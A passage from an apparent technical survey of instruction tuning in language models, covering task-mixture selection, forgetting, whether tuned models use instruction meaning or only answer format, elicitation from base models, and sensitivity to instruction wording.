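In the motor-control experiments, the identity of the sources in a mixture explained 77% of the variation in accuracy for the largest Qwen3 model and 75% for Mistral, after allowing for differences between targets. The number of sources alone explained 11% and 0.3%, respectively. Adding interactions between every pair of sources, which the additive formula leaves out, raised the variation explained from 77% to 84% for Qwen3 and from 75% to 85% for Mistral.

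This is consistent with the gains that Longpre and colleagues found when they added hundreds of randomly chosen tasks to the Flan Collection. Their result shows that the added tasks were useful on average for the tests they chose. It doesn't show how many individual tasks were harmful, which could only be tested by removing tasks one at a time.

### Choosing tasks for a target

One simple rule suggested by the map is to keep every source whose effect on the target is positive before subtracting the average, and drop the rest. For multi-hop questions on the largest Qwen3, this leaves definitions, causal explanations, blank-filling and term-matching. Before training on either mixture, the researchers recorded a prediction that these four sources would beat the uniform mixture of all seven by 9.9 points. The actual gain was 11.9 points, from 22% to 34%.

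The untuned model scored 20%, so training on everything barely improved on it. On critiques, the untuned model scored 7%, the model trained on the uniform mixture scored 8%, and the model trained on the selected mixture scored 16%.

Siboni and Rostami made eight such predictions across the two large models and a second set of texts, abstracts on cancer immunotherapy. The predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 points for a baseline that assumed no effect. Six of the eight selected mixtures scored higher than the uniform one. The other two, both for causal explanations, scored slightly lower, but the differences were within the noise.

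Choosing the sources most similar to the target worked less well. For multi-hop questions, the five most similar sources included critiques, and the largest Qwen3 scored 12.9 points lower with these five than with the map's mixture. Critiques and multi-hop answers come from the same papers and have nearly the same average length (37 and 35 words), so a program that compares texts rates them as similar. The reason critiques are harmful is still unknown.

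Models trained on a mixture selected for one target task scored on average 2.4 points lower on other tasks than models trained on the uniform mixture, so a developer who wants a general model cannot simply optimise for one task. Measuring the effects between tasks takes fairly little computation. Mixtures selected using a map from 24 training runs were nearly as good as those selected using the full set of runs. For the largest Qwen3 model, the 24 runs took about 22 hours on one graphics processor.

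The map also carried over between models. Mixtures that the researchers selected with the largest Qwen3 beat the uniform mixture in 11 of 12 comparisons on smaller ones. The map for the cancer abstracts differed noticeably, but that dataset was also much smaller, so the change of subject may not explain the difference.

A program scored written answers by checking whether they were similar enough to a reference answer from GPT-5-mini, and no person judged their quality. Some of the gains may therefore reflect a change in style. When the researchers counted only one-sentence answers, the two largest gains remained, but two smaller effects disappeared or reversed.

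Smaller mixtures also contain more examples from each source, 1,500 with four sources and 857 with seven. This can hardly explain the damage from critiques, because dropping only the critiques raises the number per source from 857 to just 1,000.

### Further training on a new task

Pairwise studies measure how training on one task affects performance on another, but a developer choosing a starting model needs to know how instruction tuning as a whole affects later training. Published results on that question conflict.

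In *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) tuned T5-Large on 619 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and held out 93 tasks from 11 other categories for testing. Instruction tuning made the model much better at the new tasks when its prompt contained solved examples. But when the researchers trained LoRA matrices on up to 40 examples of each new task, the original T5 adapted faster and scored higher than the tuned model. The tuned model remained behind even when its prompts also included solved examples, as they had during instruction tuning.

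They attribute the loss to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new data overwrites abilities from earlier training. On this account, the tuned model lost some of the general knowledge that makes a pretrained network easy to adapt.

Longpre and colleagues found the opposite for Flan-T5, the T5 model tuned on the Flan Collection. They trained Flan-T5 and the original T5 separately on single tasks for 100,000 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. On five datasets absent from the Flan Collection, Flan-T5 improved much faster than T5 and peaked higher. In some cases, mostly on tasks with little training data, Flan-T5 with no further training beat a T5 trained on the task.

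*Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners* (Gupta, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection of tasks as Mueller and colleagues, but its findings agree with the Flan-T5 result. It compared Tk-Instruct with the original T5 on 119 new tasks, training a separate model for each task. With 1,000 examples per task, Tk-Instruct averaged 71.7 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers, while T5's scores work out to an average of about 68.9. With all the available data, Tk-Instruct averaged 72.0 and T5 averaged 71.0.

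| | Mueller and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Longpre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | T5, about 770 million parameters | T5, 3 billion | T5, 3 billion |
| Instruction tuning | 619 tasks, up to 5,000 examples each | 757 tasks, 100 examples each | Flan Collection, 1,836 tasks |
| New tasks | 93, from new categories | 119, from new categories | Five datasets, mostly of familiar types |
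| Further training | LoRA, at most 40 examples per task | From 100 examples per task to all available | Up to 100,000 steps of 128 sequences |
| Better starting point | Base model | Tuned model | Tuned model |

The choice of new tasks explains part of the disagreement. Of Longpre and colleagues' five datasets, two test inference and two test question answering, and Flan-T5 had already trained on many tasks of both kinds in the Flan Collection. Mueller and colleagues used a harder test by holding out whole categories of task, but Gupta and colleagues did the same.

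The amount of further training does not easily explain the conflicting results, although Mueller and colleagues used at most 40 examples and Gupta and colleagues used at least 100. Tk-Instruct's lead over T5 was larger with 1,000 examples than with all the data. If the lead kept growing as the number of examples fell, it would be even larger at 40, but Mueller and colleagues found that the tuned model did worse than the untuned one.

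Differences in prompting do not satisfactorily explain the conflicting results either. Gupta and colleagues gave Tk-Instruct a definition and two solved examples with every input, while T5 received only the input, which probably exaggerates the benefit of tuning. But Mueller and colleagues also tried giving solved examples only to the tuned model, and it still did worse.

A more likely cause is the amount of instruction tuning. Tk-Instruct was tuned on about 76,000 examples, 100 for each training task, while the model with the deficit was tuned on about 1.5 million. Mueller and colleagues found that the number of examples per task makes a large difference. Model size and the use of LoRA may matter too. To separate the effect of the amount of tuning from these other factors, researchers could tune the 3-billion-parameter T5 once with 100 examples per task and once with 5,000, then train both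 versions on 40 examples of each new task.

The effect of instruction tuning varied across new tasks. Gupta and colleagues saw the largest improvements on inference tasks, while performance fell on question rewriting and title writing. Studies may therefore disagree partly because they average over different tasks.

Choosing between a base and a tuned model as a starting point is now more complicated, because the available tuned models have usually had preference training and reinforcement learning as well. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model that handles text and images, compares base and tuned versions of a small model as starting points for further pretraining and tuning. The two did about equally well in some cases, and the tuned version did better where the later training added new skills. Overall the difference was slight.

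### Reducing forgetting

Mueller and colleagues tested several ways to limit the damage. The simplest was to use fewer examples per training task, with caps ranging from 10 to 5,000. As the cap fell, the model improved both from the prompt and after further training. At 10 examples per task, the tuning set contained only 6,190 examples. Wang and colleagues had already found that about 60 examples per task were enough for good results from the prompt, and forgetting may explain why more examples did not help.

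Mixing in pretraining text also made the model forget much less. For every three steps of instruction tuning, the researchers added one step on C4, the web text on which T5 was first trained. The model's scores from the prompt rose too, although C4 contains no instructed tasks and the model had already trained on it. This agrees with what Iyer and colleagues found for OPT.

Changing how often each task appeared was less successful. Sampling tasks in proportion to their size gave better results on new tasks than sampling them equally. Equal sampling led the model to overfit the small tasks. A schedule that gradually shifted from proportional toward equal sampling also did worse than proportional sampling alone. However, no task in this collection has more than 5,000 examples, so one huge dataset could not dominate under proportional sampling.

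Mueller and colleagues argue that the two measures of transfer depend on the same underlying knowledge. Across the new tasks, they report a correlation of 0.94 between the tuned model's loss with solved examples in the prompt and its loss after training on five examples. This supports their claim less than the size of the correlation suggests, because an easy task will have a low loss on both measures.

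Comparing changes in the two measures avoids this problem. When the researchers reduced the limit from 5,000 examples per task to 50, the tasks that improved most on one measure also tended to improve most on the other, with a correlation of 0.71. This correlation is consistent with a shared cause, but it does not show that better adaptation produces better answers from the prompt.

### When generalisation appears

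Most of the improvement on new tasks can come early in tuning. *The Right Time Matters* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly tested LLaMA-2-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, during tuning. On the new tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, the model's scores rose from about 15 to over 35 within 10 training steps, or 160 examples. On that collection and two others, the average loss on new tasks reached its minimum within 50 steps.

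So few examples cannot have taught the model much about hundreds of different tasks. It must already have been able to do much of what those tasks require.

Mueller and colleagues tested their T5 every 50,000 steps. Its score from prompting alone rose until training ended at 300,000 steps, but its score after further training on a few examples fell sharply at first and then partly recovered. Stopping early would therefore have left both scores lower, at least after the first 50,000 steps.

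This is hard to reconcile with their finding that smaller tuning sets reduce forgetting, since a smaller set would normally mean a shorter run. The learning rate may explain the discrepancy. It probably declined over each run, so the checkpoint at 50,000 steps came from a model that was still changing quickly, while even a short run would end with small changes.

The two studies also disagree about when scores from the prompt stop improving, but they examined very different periods of training. Mueller and colleagues' first checkpoint came a thousand times later than the point by which LLaMA-2's loss had reached its minimum, so a rapid early gain in T5 would have ended long before they tested for it. Whether scores continue to improve after that may depend on the model, since T5-Large is much smaller than LLaMA-2-7B.

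The order of the training data affects when a model improves on new tasks. He et al. sorted training examples by how closely they resembled the test examples. Starting with the most similar made the loss on new tasks fall faster and further than random order did, while starting with the least similar was worse than random. In another run that began with dissimilar examples, the loss dropped again about halfway through, when similar ones appeared.

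They conclude that generalisation to new tasks depends partly on similarity between individual examples, even when the tasks have different names. This weakens the claim that such tasks are truly new to the model. The method requires access to the test inputs, so it is more useful for explaining generalisation than for building a general model.

Similarity was very useful to He and colleagues because they measured average loss over many varied tasks, where similar examples are likely to help more often than not. It failed to detect the harm from critiques because all of Siboni and Rostami's tasks came from the same papers, so similarity of subject was little guide to which source would help.

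Training order can also make a harmful source less damaging. Siboni and Rostami trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on definitions and critiques in two separate blocks. The model scored 9.6 points higher on multi-hop questions when the definitions came last than when the critiques did. With a constant learning rate, which gives the last block more influence, the gap grew to 15.1 points. They had predicted that putting the more helpful source last would always be better, but only this pair confirmed the prediction, out of the five they set out to test. Order made no clear difference in three pairs, and in the other the model did better when the more helpful source came first.

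## Following instructions or learning the answer format

In experiments by He and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B improved on hundreds of new tasks after training on just 160 examples. The model may have learned to act on what an instruction means, or it may have learned only what an answer should look like and relied on pretraining for everything else.

### Two hypotheses

On the *meaning hypothesis*, a tuned model uses the content of an instruction to decide which answer to give. On the *format hypothesis*, it uses the prompt only to work out which kinds of answer are allowed, and chooses among them with abilities and habits it had before tuning. Both predict higher benchmark scores after tuning, so the gains alone cannot decide between them. The predictions differ when researchers change the instruction or restrict the output:

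| Change | Meaning hypothesis | Format hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce every definition to a list of labels | Scores fall | Scores stay the same |
| Force an untuned model to give an allowed label | Most of the gain from tuning is still missing | Most of the gain appears |
| Ask for the wrong answer instead of the right one | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
| Ask for "foo" if a review is positive and "bar" if it is negative | Accuracy is above chance | Accuracy is at chance |

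The hypotheses concern what a tuned model does, regardless of whether it learned to do it during pretraining or instruction tuning. A model could use the meaning of instructions even if it learned to do so entirely during pretraining.

### Kung and Peng's argument

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) made a detailed case for the format hypothesis. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on 119 held-out tasks. The argument has four premises:

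1. The meaning of a definition hardly matters. For classification tasks, Kung and Peng cut each definition down to its labels. One task asks which of two sentences makes a story incoherent, and its simplified definition is just "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that require free text, they deleted the definition. Models trained and tested this way scored about the same as models with full definitions.
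2. Correct examples hardly matter in training. Models trained on prompts whose solved example had a wrong answer in the right form did almost as well, as long as there were no more than 50 training items per task.
3. Tuning teaches the format very quickly. One training item per task raised format correctness, the share of answers within the allowed labels, from 27% to 97%. Exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, rose from 12.8% to 43%.
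4. Guessing does equally well. A program that picks at random among the allowed labels scores 42.6%.

They conclude that most of the improvement may come from learning the output format and guessing, especially when there is little training data.

### What the definitions added

The first premise is weakened by the two correctly solved examples in that experiment's prompts, because a model can often infer a task from two examples without any definition. The experiment with wrong examples left the definition intact, so each test removed only one of the two sources of information about the task. *Weight Patching* (2026) cites evidence that models need not represent instructions and examples in the same way, so a model could lose one source and still identify the task through the other.

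The content of the examples also mattered at test time. When Kung and Peng put wrong examples in the test prompts, every model scored lower, with the largest drops on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?". Wrong examples would not have lowered the scores of a model that used examples only to learn the answer format.

Their experiment with T0 is harder to dismiss, because T0's prompts contain no solved examples. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version on prompts whose instructions were reduced to labels, and it scored 60.7, against 61.9 with the original prompts. But a prompt with a premise, a hypothesis and the labels "yes", "maybe" and "no" could describe only a few tasks. The instruction may therefore have been redundant in many of these tests. If so, those tests can't show whether the model would use an instruction it needed.

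Larger models lost slightly more. When Kung and Peng tuned LLaMA-7B on simplified definitions, exact match on classification fell from 59.2% to 56.6%, and the overlap score on free-text tasks fell from 48.8 to 45.8. They also tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, without training it on Super-NaturalInstructions. When they simplified the definitions at test time, its score fell by 3.4 points on classification and by 9.6 points on free-text tasks, from 44.4 to 34.8.

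Alpaca therefore depends on the full definition when it has to write an answer. Part of the drop may occur because the simplified free-text prompts were unfamiliar, since they lacked the instructions that Alpaca's training prompts contained. Still, the format hypothesis explains least on these tasks, because they have no labels to choose from.

### Guessing among the labels

Exact match on a classification task is the product of two quantities:

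$$E=F\times A$$

where

- $E$ is exact match over all test items;
- $F$ is format correctness;
- $A$ is accuracy among the answers that use an allowed label.

Kung and Peng give $E$ and $F$ for several models, from which one can calculate $A$. They also give some scores with *constrained decoding*, which lets a model generate only text that matches an allowed label. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Format correctness | Exact match | Accuracy among valid answers | Exact match, constrained |
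|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 100 | 42.6 | 42.6 | not applicable |
| T5, untuned | 27 | 12.8 | 47 | not reported |
| T5, one item per task | 97 | 43 | 44 | not reported |
| T5, ten items per task | 96.2 | 44.3 | 46 | 47.1 |
| T0 | 64.6 | 34.0 | 53 | 51.3 |

Results from the first training items strongly support the format hypothesis. Exact match more than tripled, but accuracy among valid answers did not improve. The comparison is rough because the untuned model gave valid answers on only about a quarter of the items, and those items may have been easier or had fewer labels to choose from.

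However, learning the format of a new task partly overlaps with using its instruction. The labels differ between tasks, and the test tasks were absent from training, so the tuned model had to take the right labels from each prompt to give a valid answer 97% of the time.

The equal scores also don't prove that the tuned model was guessing. It could average 43% by doing much better than chance on some tasks and much worse on others. Only a task-by-task comparison would rule this out.

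With 200 training items per task, exact match reached 52%, 9 points higher than with one item. Most of this gain came from choosing the right label more often, since format correctness was already 97% with one item and perfecting it would have added only about a point. The model therefore learned more than the format, but this does not show that it used the definitions, because models trained on simplified definitions improved to a similar level.

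T0's results show that exact match can greatly understate a model's ability when the model answers in the wrong format. T0 scored 34.0%, below the random baseline, but constrained decoding raised its score to 51.3%, well above the baseline and above the constrained T5 model. The size of T0's lead over T5 is not very informative, since T0 was probably the 11-billion-parameter version.

T0's gains on its own held-out tasks are also evidence against the hypothesis that tuning teaches only the answer format. The evaluation ranked only the allowed answers, so invalid answers were impossible, but tuning still raised the average score by about 19 points. The format hypothesis could explain this gain only if it included learning to compare the allowed answers, which is a good part of doing the task.

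Format remains a problem for newer models. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 instruction-tuned models on simple instructions about answer labels, and adding three solved examples increased the share of acceptable answers for only 12 of them. In one case from *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), models had to classify a film review with one word, "positive" or "negative". Models whose tuning data included instructions about output format kept to one word, while models tuned without such instructions judged the review correctly but did not keep to one word.

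### Training without instructions

Wei and colleagues ran a more direct test by removing the instructions from FLAN's training data. They trained one model on only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation, and another on inputs preceded by a tag naming the task and dataset, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". Both did substantially worse than FLAN on four groups of held-out tasks, and Wei and colleagues concluded that training with instructions is crucial to performance on new tasks.

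This result doesn't necessarily contradict Kung and Peng's, because the two experiments measure different things. Kung and Peng removed meaning from the prompts in both training and testing. The FLAN model trained on bare inputs was given instructions only in testing, where it needed them to identify the task. Its low score could reflect the unfamiliar prompt rather than a failure to learn what instructions mean. Familiarity can matter so much that models sometimes perform better with wrong but familiar instructions than with correct but new ones.

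The model trained with tags is a better control because Wei and colleagues also tested it with tags, and it still did much worse than FLAN. But the model had never seen the tag for a held-out task, and a tag describes a task less fully than a sentence does. The experiment shows that training on instructions prepares a model for new tasks better than training on tags, but it doesn't show how much of the instructions' content the model uses.

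In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a model that answers questions about images. On the 13 held-in datasets, training with bare inputs or with tags gave about the same scores as instruction tuning. On held-out datasets, instruction tuning helped significantly, while the models trained without instructions did no better than the model they started from. This suggests that a model can learn familiar tasks from any consistent prompt, but needs training with instructions to improve on new tasks.

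However, InstructBLIP is not fully independent of FLAN, because the language model in this comparison was Flan-T5, which had already been instruction-tuned. The researchers kept Flan-T5 frozen and trained only the component that selects information from the image and passes it to the language model. The experiment therefore shows that training this component with instructions makes it work better on new tasks, but it doesn't show the same for a language model.

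Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged training instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words, typically changing about a quarter of an instruction. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.0% on MMLU after training only on damaged instructions and 65.8% after training on clean ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, the scores were 66.2% and 63.0%, respectively.

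This is weak evidence that Kung and Peng's result extends to a newer and larger model. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B already scored 65.8% and 64.5% on the same tests, so these benchmarks barely measure what the model learned from tuning. The damage to the instructions was also mild, and one of the researchers' own examples, "Translate sentence French", still makes the task clear.

### Instructions that conflict with habit

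The two hypotheses are easier to separate when the instruction asks for something the model would not normally do. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, reversed prompts for nine datasets so that the right answer to the original prompt became wrong. For example, they asked for an inappropriate ending to a sentence instead of an appropriate one.

Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the right one with probability $a$. If it ignores the reversal, it scores $a$ on the original prompts and $1-a$ on the reversed ones, and its average is always 50%:

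$$\frac{a+(1-a)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}$$

Jang and colleagues found something close to this for GPT-3, Meta's OPT models, and nearly all the other models and methods they tried, including T0 and InstructGPT. Larger models did better on the original prompts and worse on the reversed ones, as one would expect if the reversal did not change their answers. Three 13-year-olds tried a sample of the questions, and the best method scored 31.3 points below them on average.

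Training on reversed prompts did not solve the problem. Small OPT models learned to give wrong answers when asked, but then did worse on the original prompts, and the average stayed near 50%. This is probably because a model trained only on reversed prompts can learn to give wrong answers without using the word that reverses the prompt.

Work from the following months suggested that the trend with size might not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) examined 11 tasks on which larger models had done worse, and found that performance on six of them improved again in still larger models. With one solved example in the prompt, none of the 11 tasks showed a steady decline. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) found that the effect of size on questions with negation also depends on how a model was trained and prompted.

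In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) changed the words that models had to output for each label in nine two-label datasets. The prompts stated which word to use for which label but included no solved examples. Some words were natural ("positive" for a positive review), some were neutral ("foo" or "lake"), and some were reversed ("negative" for a positive review).

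Models of up to 30 billion parameters did worse when neutral words such as "foo" or "lake" stood for the labels than when natural words did, but the gap almost disappeared for the strongest OpenAI models of the time. This is hard to explain by format alone, because neutral words have no connection to either label and a model can use them correctly only if it gets their meaning from the instruction.

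When the label words were reversed, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML scored significantly below 50%. Scores that low mean the models often classified the item correctly but gave the usual label instead of the requested one.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored about 50% when the datasets' own label names were swapped, but they were not guessing. They followed the instruction almost completely on sentiment classification and hardly at all on inference. On the film reviews in SST-2, swapping the labels changed ChatGPT's accuracy by 1% and lowered GPT-4's by 5%. On SICK, an inference dataset, accuracy fell by 96% and 99%, respectively. Li and colleagues suggest that inference requires more reasoning, which leaves the model less able to handle the swap. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped considerably on inference, but across all the datasets ChatGPT still scored 16.8 points lower than with natural labels, and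 GPT-4 scored 24.3 points lower.

A newer benchmark, *Inverse IFEval* (2025), has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against common habits in training data. Some ask for deliberately wrong answers, and others for program code without comments. These are some of the English scores, as judged by other language models:

| Model | All questions | Deliberately wrong answers | Code without comments |
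|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 75.7 | 78.9 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 73.7 | 75.3 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 54.2 | 58.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 40.3 | 21.9 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 72.0 |

The best models of 2025 could usually give a wrong answer when asked to, whereas in Jang and colleagues' earlier tests, larger models were worse at this than smaller ones. Models that reason before answering did much better than closely related models that don't, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' findings on step-by-step prompts. However, the instruct version of Qwen3 was better than the reasoning version at leaving out comments.

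The benchmark's developers blame the failures on supervised tuning, whose example answers follow a standard style. They did not test base models, so the failures could equally come from pretraining or from later preference training.

### Eliciting the ability from a base model

According to the *elicitation hypothesis*, pretraining already teaches a model to connect instructions with suitable answers, so a very small change should be enough to make it follow them. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, using training methods that were not designed to teach instruction following.

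The first, *response tuning*, trains a model on answers without their instructions. The researchers applied it to two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama-2 and OLMo, using the answers from 1,030 instruction-answer pairs. A judge model compared their replies to new requests with those of models trained on the full pairs. The response-tuned models won 43.3% of comparisons for Llama-2 and 43.7% for OLMo, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

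A model that has never trained on an instruction paired with an answer must have learned the connection elsewhere. To look for it in the base models, Hewitt and colleagues drew two random pairs, $(i,r)$ and $(i',r')$, and checked whether

$$p_\theta(r\mid i)>p_\theta(r'\mid i)$$

where

- $i$ is an instruction and $r$ is its own answer;
- $r'$ is the answer to another instruction, $i'$;
- $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns.

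The inequality held in 80.4% of cases for the base Llama-2 model and 77.4% for the tuned one, compared with 50% expected by chance. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The base models were as good as the tuned ones at matching an answer to its instruction. They don't produce such answers on their own, presumably because they give even higher probability to text that isn't an answer, such as another request.

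The second method was to train on instructions for a single kind of task. These are the win rates against the fully tuned models:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Mathematical word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems explained in ordinary prose how the US states got their names. A model trained on mathematics also answered general questions, but often ended its answers with a marker and a number, as every answer in its training data does. The exceptions were the models trained on chess, which replied to almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games nearly always open in one of a few ways.

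The final experiment involved no training. It multiplied the base model's token probabilities by those from three hand-written rules. One rule makes the model more likely to stop as the reply gets longer, one discourages repetition, and one raises or lowers the probability of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. With Llama-2 as the base model, this method won 24.4% of comparisons. None of the rules refers to the content of the instruction, so whatever connects the reply to the request comes from the base model.

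Response tuning teaches a model what answers look like, as the format hypothesis claims, but the tuned model's answers also fit the meaning of the request. A model can therefore learn the answer format from tuning and how to use the request's meaning from pretraining. Kung and Peng acknowledge that a pretrained model may already have some understanding of instructions, which their experiments did not examine.

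However, models tuned on one task or adjusted by rules still lost most comparisons with models trained on only about a thousand examples. FLAN's bare-input model, which was also trained without instructions, did poorly on new tasks. Its benchmarks often require one exact label, whereas Hewitt and colleagues' judge could give credit for any sensible reply.

The source of the pretrained ability is also uncertain. Llama-2's training data is not public and may contain instructions. The version of OLMo tested here gave similar results, and its developers did not deliberately include instructions in its training data. Some more recent base models, such as Olmo 3, are less suitable for such tests because they have already been trained on instruction data.

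### How much information tuning has to add

A broader version of the elicitation hypothesis, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only selects a style of answer. Critics object that scores on many tasks keep rising with large amounts of later training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides disagree partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "abilities". They propose a measure:

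$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

where

- $T$ is a task and $\delta$ is a target score on it;
- $\theta$ is the set of model parameters;
- $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model, and $\mathrm{len}(P)$ is its length in bits.

The program may contain a prompt, a few changed parameters or a compressed set of training examples. Under the hypothesis, many tasks need only a short program with the model but would need a very long one without it. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any program that reaches the target score is an upper limit.

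Programs of at most 151 kilobytes were enough for three models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to perform strongly on some of the tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. Pretraining makes the best scores possible, but reaching them with a base model typically took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After later training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores.

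This is consistent with the critics' evidence, since a base model can contain most of what a task requires and still need a lot of further training to reach its best score. But the measure counts only the length of the finished program, and even a short program may take a lot of data and computation to find. Instruction tuning also does not account for the whole reduction in length, since it is usually only one stage of later training.

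### Evidence from inside the models

Studies of model internals can look for a representation of the instruction before the model produces any answer. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 2 as a base model, after supervised tuning, and after preference training. It used pairs of tasks with the same input and different instructions, such as giving an adjective's antonym or its comparative form.

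In one experiment, researchers ran a model on the full prompt and saved its internal state at the last token of the instruction. They then ran it again with meaningless filler in place of the instruction and inserted the saved state at that position. This made the correct answer more probable, which shows that the state carries usable information about the task. Inserting the states from two layers together had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects.

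The researchers also generated 200 rewordings of each instruction and trained a simple linear classifier to identify the task from the saved state. The classifier was over 98% accurate for both the base model and the tuned ones. Base models therefore distinguish instructions by task, regardless of wording, before any official tuning. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that base models can match instructions to answers.

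It is less clear what tuning adds. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites some work in which tuning made models attend more strongly to the instruction's tokens, and other work in which it mostly changed the probability of words that affect style. The first change would help a model use an instruction's meaning, while the second would mainly affect the form of its answers, so both hypotheses have some support.

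Bigoulaeva and colleagues make a stronger claim, based on tracing which attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions) helped produce the right answer. For different instructions, the models used nearly the same heads in the early layers but different ones later. The researchers infer that the representation of the instruction selects which later parts of the network handle the input, and that base models form this representation but need tuning to use it this way.

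Their own results do not clearly support the second part. Inserting the saved state also helped the base models, so they must have used it to some extent, and elsewhere the researchers describe tuning as refining these representations rather than changing their nature. The effect was larger after tuning in the 7-billion-parameter models, but the 1-billion-parameter models showed no consistent difference. The researchers traced attention heads only in the smaller models, and they did not switch any heads off to see whether the answer changed.

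## Sensitivity to the wording of instructions

A model's internal state can indicate which task it has been given across many rewordings of the instruction, but the model may still do the task better with one wording than another. *Instruction sensitivity* is how much a model's score varies across differently worded instructions for the same task. Users word their requests differently, so a benchmark score from a single wording may not reflect the performance they get.

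### Measuring sensitivity

Suppose researchers test a model on the same items with $K$ wordings of the instruction. The average score and the sensitivity are

$$\bar s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k,\qquad S=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k-\bar s)^2}$$

where

- $s_k$ is the score with wording $k$;
- $\bar s$ is the average over all wordings;
- $S$ is the standard deviation, which is zero if every wording gives the same score.

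Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, uses this definition of sensitivity. Sanh, Webson and colleagues, who developed T0, instead report the median with the *interquartile range*, the width of the middle half of the scores. Some users care most about the worst-case score, which is the lowest $s_k$. These measures can rank two models differently, as in this invented example with ten wordings:

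| Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with every wording | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 70 with nine wordings, 40 with one | 67 | 9.5 | 0 | 40 |

The second model is better on average and with most wordings, but the first is safer for someone who can't choose the wording. The one bad wording does not affect the interquartile range.

Developers rarely publish any of these measures of spread. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) point out in *POSIX* that standard benchmarks report only performance and that model announcements often contain no analysis of sensitivity. If two models have the same benchmark score, users will generally prefer the less sensitive one.

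A model can show low sensitivity to wording because it can't do the task. Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the inference dataset RTE with ten wordings. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt its developers had published. Its scores with the other nine had a median of 52.96% and an interquartile range of only 1.28 points. RTE has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%, and GPT-3's scores were stable across these nine wordings only because they were all close to chance.

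Sanh and colleagues nevertheless suggest that T0 could be more robust than GPT-3. That is reasonable if robustness means doing the task well with most wordings, but comparing only the spread of their scores would not support it. The experiment also shows the danger of testing a single prompt. GPT-3's developers had reported 63.5% on RTE, and Sanh and colleagues suspect this score came from the best of several prompts.

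### More templates and more datasets

One aim of T0's varied templates was to make the model less dependent on particular wordings. To test this, Sanh and colleagues trained versions of T0 on different numbers of templates and datasets. They then counted how many held-out datasets had a higher median, and how many had a narrower interquartile range across the test prompts:

| Change in the training data | Median rose | Spread narrowed |
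|---|---|---|
| From 1 template per dataset to an average of 5.7 | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| From 5.7 to 8.03, adding templates that change the task | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| From 39 datasets to 49 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| From 49 datasets to 55 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Training on a single template per dataset raised scores well above those of the base model but did not consistently narrow their spread. Adding templates usually raised scores further and narrowed the spread. The researchers describe the decrease in spread as consistent, but the evidence for this is weaker than their summary suggests. The spread narrowed on 7 of 11 datasets, and it would narrow on at least that many about 27% of the time if extra templates had no effect and each dataset was equally likely to go either way.

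Adding datasets raised every median but mostly did not narrow the spread. One likely reason is that a new dataset changes the questions as well as the wording. The model learns more about which differences in wording to ignore from new templates for an existing dataset, because they reword the same questions.

The spread in performance across prompts can widen without making any user worse off. On ANLI, an inference dataset, some prompts always did badly, so the gap between good and bad prompts grew when the others improved.

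### Familiar and unfamiliar instructions

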